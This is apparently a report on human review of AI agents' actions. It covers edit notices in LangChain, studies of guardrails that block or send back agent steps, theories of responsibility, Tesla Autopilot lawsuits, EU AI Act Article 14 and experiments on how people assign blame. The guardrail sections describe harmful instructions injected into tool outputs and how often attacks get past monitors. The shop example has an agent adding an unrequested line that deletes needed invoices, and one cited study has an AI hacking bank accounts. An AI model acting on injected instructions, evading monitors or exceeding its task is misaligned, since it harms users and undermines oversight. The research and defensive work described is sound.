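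The note's position also caused an error, because OpenAI's interface requires the result of a call to follow the call directly and the note came between them. zhangzhefang-github fixed the error by moving the note into the model's own message, but the history then showed the model writing words it had not written.

LangChain's current notice avoids these difficulties. It appears just before the tool's result, and the original call stays in the model's message. The notice includes the exact call that ran, a statement that a reviewer deliberately replaced the original, and an instruction not to issue the original again. It contains no claim about the rest of the task. Developers can reword or remove the notice.

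LangChain's JavaScript documentation describes this notice only for per-call mode, even though the JavaScript version also groups calls by default. Teams that rely on the notice should check that their agent receives it.

Disclosure seems better for the shop. The agent needs to know which orders still exist, and seeing both dates may help it get the next command right. But LangChain gives no figures for how often an agent reconsiders or repeats an edited call, so nobody can weigh that risk precisely. Disclosure also shows the agent which calls attract a reviewer's attention, which could matter if the developer later trains it on these conversations and penalises edits.

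### Sending the step back with reasons

Evidence on rejection comes mostly from studies of guardrails, programs that check an agent's steps before they run. In three studies from 2026, the guardrail is a language model that can block a step and explain why. The agent then writes the next version itself, so these studies test vetoes with explanations, not edits.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested a guardrail with three decisions: proceed, refuse or update. "Update" is for a legitimate task that has picked up a harmful instruction, for example from a web page the agent has read. The guardrail explains the problem, and the agent revises its plan and submits it for another check, up to three times.

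The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter model for this job on examples of agents at work, with explanations written by GPT-5.4. The test paired 51 ordinary tasks with 40 harmful instructions, which they inserted either into the user's request or into a tool's output. The table averages the results over both kinds of attack and four agents.

| Guardrail | Attack succeeded | Original task completed | Agent refused |
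|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.45% | 28.45% | 5.29% |
| The same model without the special training | 5.48% | 26.42% | 56.93% |
| The trained model | 10.42% | 68.60% | 20.41% |

The untrained guardrail could also send steps back for revision, but it usually led the agent to refuse the whole task. A guardrail therefore needs both the option to send a step back and the ability to recognise when part of the task is worth saving. Training improved that ability, but the trained guardrail also let more attacks through.

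When the trained guardrail returned a plan for updating, it approved or refused the plan after one further revision 93.4% of the time. The benefit depended on the agent. For GPT-5.1 with harmful instructions in a tool's output, the guardrail cut successful attacks from 27.43% to 11.37%, but task completion rose only slightly, from 70.42% to 72.75%.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) is more relevant because the shop's problem involves no attacker. It tests a computer-using agent on 45 harmless tasks in settings where an easy shortcut would cause damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser that also contains history that should stay. Deleting all the browser's history completes the task but destroys too much, as the wide deletion does.

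The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, checked each step. If Gemini blocked a step, the agent received the reason and could try up to two more times. If those attempts also failed, the run ended.

| Outcome | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed with damage | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped after repeated rejections | Not applicable | 4.4% |

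The guardrail changed the outcome of only three tasks. It turned one damaging run into a safe one, stopped another damaging run, and stopped one run that would have been safe. The main problem was probably detection. In a separate test, the same guardrail classified 79.9% of all sample actions correctly, but only half of those taken from these modified tasks. Without a guardrail, the agent did worst on tasks where it could destroy or overwrite data.

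The shop example shows how much detection matters. Suppose a guardrail checks the original mix of proposals (70% wide deletions, 20% correct ones and 10% questions) and never flags a good one. A blocked command earns 0, and a corrected one earns +6.

| Wide deletions caught | Average reward if the guardrail only blocks them | Average reward if every one caught gets corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.60 | −5.60 |
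| Half | −2.10 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 4.48 |

A guardrail that catches 50% of mistakes and corrects them perfectly leaves the shop worse off than one that catches 90% and corrects none. The choice between editing and rejecting matters most once the guardrail catches most mistakes.

Verma, Prasun and Kumar's *RAIL Guard* (July 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of revision. They ran four models on 400 scenarios involving tools such as databases, email and payments. One version checked only the model's text, another checked the proposed tool call, and a third also returned blocked calls so that the agent could revise its plan.

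| What the guardrail did | Unsafe calls that ran | Tasks completed, according to the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 70.2% |
| Checked the model's text | 8.1% | 71.0% |
| Checked the tool call | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| Checked the call and allowed revision | 7.1% | 71.3% |

The paper highlights a 33% reduction in unsafe calls, from 10.6% to 7.1%. Most of that reduction came from checking the calls. Adding revision lowered the rate by only 0.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agents attempted just 31 revisions in 1,600 runs. None switched to another unsafe call, which is encouraging, but 31 attempts are too few to say much about how well agents revise.

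The completion rates are also unclear. The main text reports 70.2% to 71.3%, while a chart caption gives 34% to 38%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. About half of the scenarios may have been legitimate tasks, and the lower figures may count completed tasks as a share of all scenarios. Both sets of figures vary little across the four versions, which supports the claim that the guardrail did not reduce completion, but neither reliably estimates how often the agents succeeded.

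The results for files and databases are the most relevant to the shop. With checking and revision, the share of runs that included an unsafe call fell from 21.5% to 10.5%. That is still a lot when a single call can erase a year of orders.

### Letting a second model write the correction

If a second model edits the agent's work, the agent doesn't have to understand and act on feedback, but the edit may depart from what the user wanted. Verma and colleagues measured this trade-off on 426 written answers that had failed a check of eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. They tried three ways of fixing the answers, and a separate model, GPT-5.2, rated how useful the results were from 1 to 5. The original answers averaged 4.70.

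| Response to a failed answer | Passed on all eight qualities | Passed on the five easier to fix | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again without a reason | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Return the answer to the same model with reasons | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Have a second model rewrite it | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The second model's rewrites almost always passed, but they made the answers 22.3% less useful. They also changed the original meaning more than the first model's own revisions did. The pass rate may overstate the second model's performance, because it was instructed to satisfy the eight qualities used for scoring.

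This is the only one of these experiments in which someone other than the agent rewrites its output, so it comes closest to testing an edit. But the output is a written answer, which has no effect until somebody reads it, and the rewrite can change every sentence. Correcting the year in a database command is a much smaller change, so it may not cause the same loss of usefulness.

For actions, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail called ReGuard that supplies its own corrections. In their main test, a language model steers a simulated car past obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead. ReGuard scores each choice by how close the car will come to a crash, even if the steering afterwards is as good as possible:

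Q(s, a) = min( distance after this step, smallest distance on the best path from there )

Suppose driving straight ahead leaves the car 1 metre from an obstacle, but no steering can then prevent a collision, so the second distance and the score are both −0.2. If turning left leaves 2 metres now and at least 0.5 metres later, its score is 0.5. ReGuard allows the agent's choice if its score is positive and otherwise substitutes the choice with the highest score. A guardrail that checked only the next step would accept driving straight ahead, because the car would still be 1 metre from the obstacle.

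ReGuard learns these scores by trial in the simulator. When it steered the car alone, it reached the goal 77.3% of the time. A version with exact information about the surroundings reached it 85.2% of the time, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, did so 39.5% of the time.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other language models and compared it with a guardrail that could only stop the car. All three models had their highest success rate with ReGuard. The stopping guardrail had the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened. Its success rate was no higher than with no guardrail.

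They also gave the stopping guardrail a separate program for steering out of danger. This barely helped, because the guardrail looked only one step ahead and often flagged danger too late for the steering to work. ReGuard had a similar weakness, recognising only 56% of the agent's proposed actions from which its own steering could not recover.

In another experiment, ReGuard advised a second language model, which acted as a simulated driver and could ignore the advice. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so it only had to persuade the driver.

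| Simulated driver | Reached the goal without advice | Reached the goal with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% |
| Follows advice only if it seems urgent | 26.4% | 41.6% |

The advice helped, but the reluctant driver still failed in 57.1% of runs. The main drawback of sending a step back is that the agent may receive a good reason and still act badly. A program that carries out the correction itself avoids this risk, but its correction has to be right.

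In a shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods, but the result suggests that a capable general model may be able to supply simple corrections.

ReGuard replaces the agent's action instead of editing it, because a choice between left, right and straight ahead has no parts to preserve. The driving tests therefore show that a good substitute can work better than stopping, but they don't compare it with rejecting the action, explaining why and letting the agent try again. There may be no time for another try in a fast-moving car, but the shop's deletion can be delayed while the agent makes one.

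## Who is responsible for an action that was corrected

When a corrected action does harm, asking who is responsible can mean asking whose choices made a difference to the outcome (causal responsibility), who deserves criticism or punishment (moral blame), or who has to pay compensation or face a penalty under a particular country's law (legal liability). Moral blame also depends on what each person knew and could have done.

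Whether someone caused a harm, is to blame for it, and must pay for it are separate questions, and their answers can differ. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern discuss a child whose father is killed when the child pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity. The child caused the death but is hardly to blame for it. A law can also make a carmaker pay for a fault that nobody at the company could have foreseen.

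Two versions of the shop example show where the main views disagree. In the first, the bad edit, the agent correctly writes a command to delete the orders from before 2024. The reviewer misreads the owner's request, changes 2024 to 2025 and runs the command, and the shop loses its 2024 orders.

In the second case, called the missed line, the agent writes the wrong year and also adds a line nobody asked for, which deletes the invoices for the same orders. The reviewer corrects the year but overlooks the added line, and the shop loses invoices it needs.

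### The last person to shape the command

The simplest view is that the last person to shape the action is responsible for it. Chockler and Halpern recount an example from Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, a standard work of legal philosophy. One person throws a lit cigarette into the undergrowth near a forest. Just as the fire is about to go out, a second person deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. According to Hart and Honoré, only the second person caused the forest fire, even if the first had meant to start one.

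On this view, the reviewer is responsible for the bad edit, since the agent's own command would have done what the owner wanted. The comparison with the fire is loose, though, because the person with the oil knew what it would do, while the reviewer was trying to help.

Under this view, it is unclear who is responsible for the missed line. The reviewer handled the command last but didn't write the second line. If running a command means taking responsibility for all of it, a reviewer who fixes one fault is responsible for every other fault in it. Rejecting the command would then be safer for the reviewer, even when an edit would serve the shop better. But if the reviewer is responsible only for the year, nobody is responsible for the second line, because the agent that wrote it can't be held to account.

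### The person who sets the goal and supervises

To decide who is responsible, the philosopher Sven Nyholm looks at the whole working relationship between people and machine instead of the last step. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (De Jong, 2019) describes and criticises his view. Nyholm argues that an automated car works with people, who lead the collaboration. Even if the car does most of the driving, people set its goals, supervise it and can stop or update it. He concludes that people are responsible for what the car does, and that the task is to find out which of them are most responsible.

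He proposes five questions for this. They were written for cars, but they also fit the shop.

| Nyholm's question, adapted to the shop | Answer |
|---|---|
| Under whose supervision is the agent working? | The reviewer's |
| Who can start it, take over from it or stop it? | The owner and the reviewer |
| Whose preferences about how to work does it follow? | The owner's and the developer's |
| Who is best placed to watch what it does? | The reviewer |
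| Who understands how it works? | The developer |

The reviewer is most responsible for the bad edit, because they supervised the agent and changed a correct command. Responsibility for the missed line is more divided. The reviewer was best placed to catch it, but the developer is more likely to know why the agent adds unrequested lines and can update the agent to stop.

Nyholm's approach also helps when the tax office asks for the 2023 orders, which the owner had wanted deleted. On the last-person view, the reviewer is responsible because they ran the command, whereas on Nyholm's the owner is responsible because they set the goal. Nyholm's answer seems right unless the reviewer knew the shop had to keep the records.

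De Jong objects that the five questions can point to different people. In one of Nyholm's scenarios, a driver tells an automated car to go to the grocery store and the car company's software chooses the route. If the car crashes simply because it was in the wrong place at the wrong time, the driver and the company both influenced where it was, but they were hardly working as a team. De Jong argues that identifying the people involved doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them.

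The objection is strongest when the owner, the reviewer and the developer work for different organisations. If the shop's owner also reviews the commands, most of the answers in the table point to the same person.

### How close each choice came to deciding the outcome

Chockler and Halpern offer a way to measure causal responsibility. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular choice. If the smallest number of changes is k, the degree of responsibility is

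1 / (1 + k)

A choice that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

These degrees add up to about 1.83 in the first election and 6 in the second. They don't need to add up to 1, because each measures how close one choice came to being decisive. By contrast, a jury that divides fault between two parties splits a fixed total, so a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other.

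The formula assigns these degrees in the shop:

| What happened | Degrees of responsibility | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bad edit | Owner's request 1, agent's command 1, reviewer's edit 1 | 3 |
| Missed line | Agent's second line 1, reviewer's oversight 1 | 2 |
| Missed line, with a second reviewer who also overlooks it | Agent's second line 1, each reviewer's oversight 1 | 3 |
| Missed line, in a database that deletes such invoices anyway | Agent's second line ½, reviewer's oversight ½, database setting ½ | 1.5 |

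The bad edit needed all three contributions, since there would have been no command without the request and nothing to edit without the command. For simplicity, the other rows leave out the owner's request. Adding a second reviewer does not reduce the first one's responsibility, because either could have prevented the loss. The degrees of responsibility fall only in the last row, where the invoices would have disappeared even if the reviewer had removed the second line.

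The formula treats the owner's harmless request and the reviewer's mistake alike, so it can't identify who was at fault. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which takes into account what a person believed before acting:

blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

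In the shop, the owner had almost no reason to expect a reviewer to ruin a correct command, so the owner's degree of blame for the bad edit is close to 0. If the reviewer thought there was a 2% chance that the second line would do harm, the reviewer's degree of blame for the missed line is 0.02.

That result is too lenient on a careless reviewer, who can avoid blame by not thinking about the risk. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care more about what someone should have known. They give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects. By that standard, the careless reviewer's degree of blame is close to 1 if a careful reviewer would have read the second line and recognised the danger. The choice of standard is a moral or legal decision, which the formula does not determine.

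The definitions also leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, both of which matter morally, as well as differences in the size of their contributions. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights to capture those differences. In their example, a porch that can hold 999 pounds of rubbish collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds on it and another dumps 100. They give both people a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and want the first person's to be higher. But the porch would have held either load alone, so their formula gives both people a degree of 1, with or without weights.

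They also mention the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that does divide a fixed total. It averages the difference each party makes by joining, over every order in which the parties could join. When an outcome needs contributions from two parties, each gets half. These shares add up as a jury's do, but they still don't account for fault.

### The designers of the arrangement

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take too much of the blame, even when they had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing blame, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

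Elish's term describes how blame ends up in the wrong place. It supports holding designers responsible when they give someone a job that the person could not realistically do. Suppose the shop's software sends the reviewer 300 commands an hour, one every 12 seconds, and shows only the first line of each unless the reviewer clicks for more. Sooner or later, the reviewer will miss a harmful second line. The people who designed the screen and set the pace should then answer for much of the damage.

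The reviewer's bad edit makes the designers less responsible. The reviewer had the owner's request, chose the year and could have checked it. But the designers let an edited command run without a second check, and the software could have warned the reviewer that the edit would delete orders from a different year.

Designers may not deserve much blame either. The philosopher John Danaher, whose argument de Jong also discusses, describes a "retribution gap". After a serious harm, people want to punish someone who deserves it. A robot that causes the harm is not a fitting target because it lacks the necessary intentions and sensitivity to moral reasons. When a machine has learned its behaviour, it can also be hard to decide what its designers should have foreseen.

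Strict liability, which requires a party to pay even if it was not at fault, can ensure that victims receive compensation, but it doesn't establish that anyone deserves punishment. Danaher also considers making someone, such as a company's senior managers, answer for everything the company's robots do. He warns that the punishment might seem undeserved, that the standard could discourage useful technology, and that it would be hard to apply when many organisations build a system together. De Jong adds that blame spread across many people may not add up to the right amount.

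The bad edit leaves little or no gap in responsibility, since a person made an identifiable mistake. The reviewer may deserve only mild blame for a serious loss, but the same is true of many accidents without any AI. The missed line could leave a larger gap, because the agent wrote it, the reviewer may have had 12 seconds to notice it, and the developer may never have seen the agent do such a thing.

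Danaher's gap could then lead to the misplaced blame that Elish describes. People who want someone to punish may settle on the reviewer, whose name is on the edited command. Experiments could test whether they do. An edit increases this risk because it clearly shows that a person was involved, but not how much of the command that person understood.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A US jury has heard a case involving a partial override. The facts below come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

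On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot controlling the steering and speed. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that type of road. McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph, while Autopilot continued to steer.

About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. McGee later dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a junction. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not use its emergency brakes. It drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

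Autopilot stayed engaged to some degree, since McGee never pressed the accelerator by more than 20%. But the two sides disagreed about whether accelerating past the speed limit had disabled Autopilot's control of speed and braking, and the separate emergency brake.

This matters because the crash resembles both of the shop's cases. If McGee's override disabled the emergency brake, his edit did more than raise the speed, and the question is whether Tesla should have designed the override to do that. If the brake was still active, any failure to stop came from a part of the system he hadn't changed. He caused the extra speed in either case, and a car has about 1.9 times as much kinetic energy at 62 mph as at 45 mph.

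There was strong evidence against McGee. He acknowledged that watching the road was his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. In three months, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. The strikeouts also counted against Tesla, which had not significantly restricted his use of the system. According to the owner's manual, the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla allowed drivers to turn it on elsewhere.

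Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, which is a legal version of the last-person view. According to Stempel (2025), Judge Beth Bloom had written before the trial that McGee's unsafe driving did not necessarily make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

In August 2025, the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who was not a defendant, and 33% to Tesla. The total award was $329 million, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million in compensatory damages, or about $43 million, and all of the $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.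 It had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The shares of responsibility the jury assigned differ from the measures of causal contribution. Suppose the crash would not have happened if either McGee had watched the road or Tesla had designed the system differently.

| Measure | McGee | Tesla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
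| Jury's share of fault | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

The first two rows depend on the alternative design used for comparison. A car that braked for the Tahoe might have prevented the crash, but a car without Autopilot might not have, because, as the plaintiffs' experts conceded, McGee could still have dropped his phone and looked down. The jury also had to judge how badly each side had behaved, which neither formula measures.

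When two people are at fault, the law sometimes lets the injured party recover full compensation from one of them. Chockler and Halpern describe two children whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. Each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under a common American rule called joint and several liability, the bottle's owner could recover the full $100 from one child if the other had no money. In *Benavides*, however, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation.

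In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was pending in August 2026, according to *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a page about the case from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla.

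Part of the appeal concerns punishment more than the division of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, and stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The limit would leave the 33% finding in place.

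### Full throttle in Katy, Texas

In a more recent crash, the driver overrode the software much more strongly. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that he had overridden it by pushing hard on the accelerator (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). He had pressed the pedal to 100% (ABC News, 2026, *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house*), and the car reached more than 70 mph.

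The finding comes from a preliminary report, and the victim's family is suing both Tesla and the driver, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). A second federal agency, which regulates vehicle safety, is investigating.

The two crashes raise different questions about causation. Nkozi Knight, a reader commenting on Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), argues that *Benavides* was about relying too much on limited automation. The driver in Katy, Knight says, commanded full acceleration and should not be able to shift the main blame to the car. Knight adds that Tesla should still face questions, such as whether the car detected the end of the drivable space.

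That distinction is persuasive if the driver's full acceleration caused the crash. In Katy, the most obvious danger came from the driver's edit, whereas in *Benavides* the driver changed the speed and relied on the automation for much of the rest. Even so, a driver can press the wrong pedal by accident, so Katy also raises the question of whether a car should be designed to accept full throttle when a house is directly ahead. Pressing the pedal may be enough to make the driver a cause of the crash, but his moral blame depends on why he pressed it.

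### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with overrides before any harm occurs. It requires designers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's published text, *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

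The article doesn't mention changing part of an output and letting the rest go ahead, although "override" and "intervene" seem broad enough to cover it. The three verbs in the phrase suggest different protections. For example, a reviewer can override a deletion before it runs, but reversing it afterwards requires a backup.

Article 14 partly addresses Elish's concern. A system's provider must help overseers understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A provider that gave reviewers 12 seconds and showed them only half a command would have trouble meeting that standard. But the article does not assign liability when an override goes wrong.

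For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This makes a mistake less likely, but if both people confirm a false match, it doesn't make either of them less responsible, as with the shop's second reviewer.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems with certain uses in sensitive areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. For AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay covers the first three sections of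 the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 14 is in the second section, so it is delayed too.

An agent that only deletes old orders for a shop would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 may not apply to it. The shop and its software supplier would do better to agree in advance who pays for a bad edit and who pays for a missed line.

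## How people assign blame and feel control when an action is corrected

Philosophers of responsibility ask who should be blamed for a corrected action. Psychologists have tested whom people actually blame, usually by having them read about an accident and rate everyone involved. Other experiments have tested whether people still feel in control when a machine changes their actions.

### A wrong correction and a missed one

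In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018, journal version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues told people in the US about cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, while the second watches and steps in if the main driver makes a mistake. Each driver can be a human or a machine.

In one story, the main driver correctly stays in lane, but the second driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. In the other, a pedestrian is in the car's lane, the main driver wrongly keeps going, and the second driver does nothing. The wrong swerve resembles the shop's bad edit, in which the reviewer ruins a correct command. The second driver's failure to step in resembles the missed line, in which the reviewer overlooks a harmful command.

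In the first study, 786 people rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings hardly differed, so the table combines them.

| Main driver and second driver | Wrong intervention: main, second | Missed intervention: main, second |
|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 21, 84 | 74, 74 |
| Human, machine | 19, 84 | 78, 53 |
| Machine, human | 16, 87 | 57, 73 |
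| Machine, machine | 22, 81 | 68, 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, people blamed a machine less when it shared the car with a human than with another machine. The blame given to a human driver hardly depended on the partner. This differs a little from Elish's crumple zone, because the machine was blamed less but the human was not clearly blamed more.

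A second study, with 779 people, found the same pattern and added cars with a single driver. A lone machine that failed to swerve got as much blame as a lone human (76 points each). When a human shared control, the machine's blame rating was about 60 as the main driver and 49 as the second. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the drop. The difference disappeared in a third study, with 973 people, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

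When a human supervisor fails to intervene, scaling the ratings to add up to 100% gives the human 56% and the machine 44%, a more even split than the jury's 67% and 33% in *Benavides*. Awad and colleagues worry that jurors will assign carmakers too little blame when the human and the machine both make mistakes, and suggest national safety rules as a remedy.

People also blame whoever made the mistake in situations that don't involve cars. In a scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party, either a human or an AI, told the other to make money, and the other independently decided to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more than the one who gave the order, whether the hacker was the human or the AI.

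These stories only partly match the shop example. The second driver's swerve replaces the main driver's action completely, so it is a brief takeover rather than a partial override. Also, no story has a second driver who corrects one mistake and overlooks another, as the reviewer does with the missed line. People might credit the reviewer for fixing the year, or they might take the edit as proof that the reviewer had read the whole command.

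### Drivers who could hardly have stepped in

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people excuse a driver who had little chance of preventing a crash. Each of 250 people read one of five stories about an automated car that had driven itself well for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver did not take over, and the car crashed. In some stories the driver had been paying attention, and in others the driver had been distracted, either on purpose (looking for a podcast, for example) or because their mind had wandered.

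Readers rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower out of 100 than an attentive driver's, and they thought drivers with less awareness were less able to take control. But they blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more, and they blamed drivers whose minds wandered as much as drivers who chose to do something distracting. Overall, readers held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and its manufacturer about 56 points less.

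Extra blame seems fair for a driver who chose to look for a podcast. It is harder to justify for a driver whose mind wandered, because watching a machine for a long time makes people's minds wander. People might have just as little sympathy for the shop's reviewer, who has 12 seconds for each command.

People can hold a driver less responsible when an AI assists, even if the AI never touches the controls. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) described a driver whose AI assistant could only give warnings, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was active in some stories and inactive in others. In total, 746 people rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. A follow-up with 194 people replaced the assistant with a non-AI warning device.

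| Change in rating when the assistant or device was active | Driver | Assistant or device |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Device without AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

After a crash, people still rated the active AI 68 points less responsible than the driver. When the driver avoided the crash, they gave the two roughly equal credit, even though they described the AI as a tool.

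Longin and colleagues report that the device without AI had no effect on the driver's responsibility. But their confidence interval for the driver's 17-point drop excludes zero, so an ordinary warning device may also reduce the responsibility people assign to a driver. The difference between the two assistants is clearer in how responsible people held each of them, because only the AI was held more responsible when it was active.

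In all three papers, people held the human more responsible than the machine when neither had prevented the crash. The papers differ on whether the machine's involvement reduces the human's responsibility, but they also compared different things. Switching an assistant on lowered the driver's responsibility rating. Replacing a human partner with a machine barely changed it, and making the driver less able to respond did not lower it.

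Findings differ on whether people blame a machine driving alone more than a human driving alone. Awad and colleagues found equal blame for both. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes, in two studies with 198 and 317 people. Participants in the second study had expected machines to make more mistakes than humans, so disappointment is unlikely to explain the extra blame. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard.

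All these experiments use short stories that state who did what. People may assign blame differently when they first have to work out what happened, as the jury in *Benavides* had to.

### Drafts that a person edits or approves

The experiment closest to the shop reviewer's situation concerns a legal decision. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, told 300 people about a recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information and led to an inappropriate outcome. Each person read one of three versions and rated the human reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7.

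| What the AI did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Reviewer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.07 |
| Drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.32 |

Readers assigned most of the responsibility to the reviewer while the reviewer could revise the draft, but assigned more to the AI once the reviewer had little left to do. They were more forgiving than those who judged the distracted drivers, possibly because the reviewer's job had become smaller, whereas the driver still had a duty to take over.

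The three versions changed the AI's task, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It also didn't compare a reviewer who edited the draft with one who approved it unchanged. The participants were all aged 18 to 35 and lived in one city.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to find the opposite. In four studies, they gave about 1,800 people stories in which a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The stories didn't reveal which member was at fault. Participants held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI instead of a person. This happened even when they had to imagine being the human member. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief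 that an AI has less freedom to choose what it does.

The two results are consistent if they depend on whom the person is compared with. A person who works with an AI may get less blame than one who does nearly everything alone, but more than one who shares the work with a colleague. The comparison with a colleague is uncertain, because Awad and colleagues found that a human driver was blamed about as much with a human partner as with an AI.

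Changing an AI's recommendation may carry its own risk. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The doctor had given a standard or non-standard dose, and had followed or rejected an AI's advice. The 2,808 people in the analysis rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

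| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
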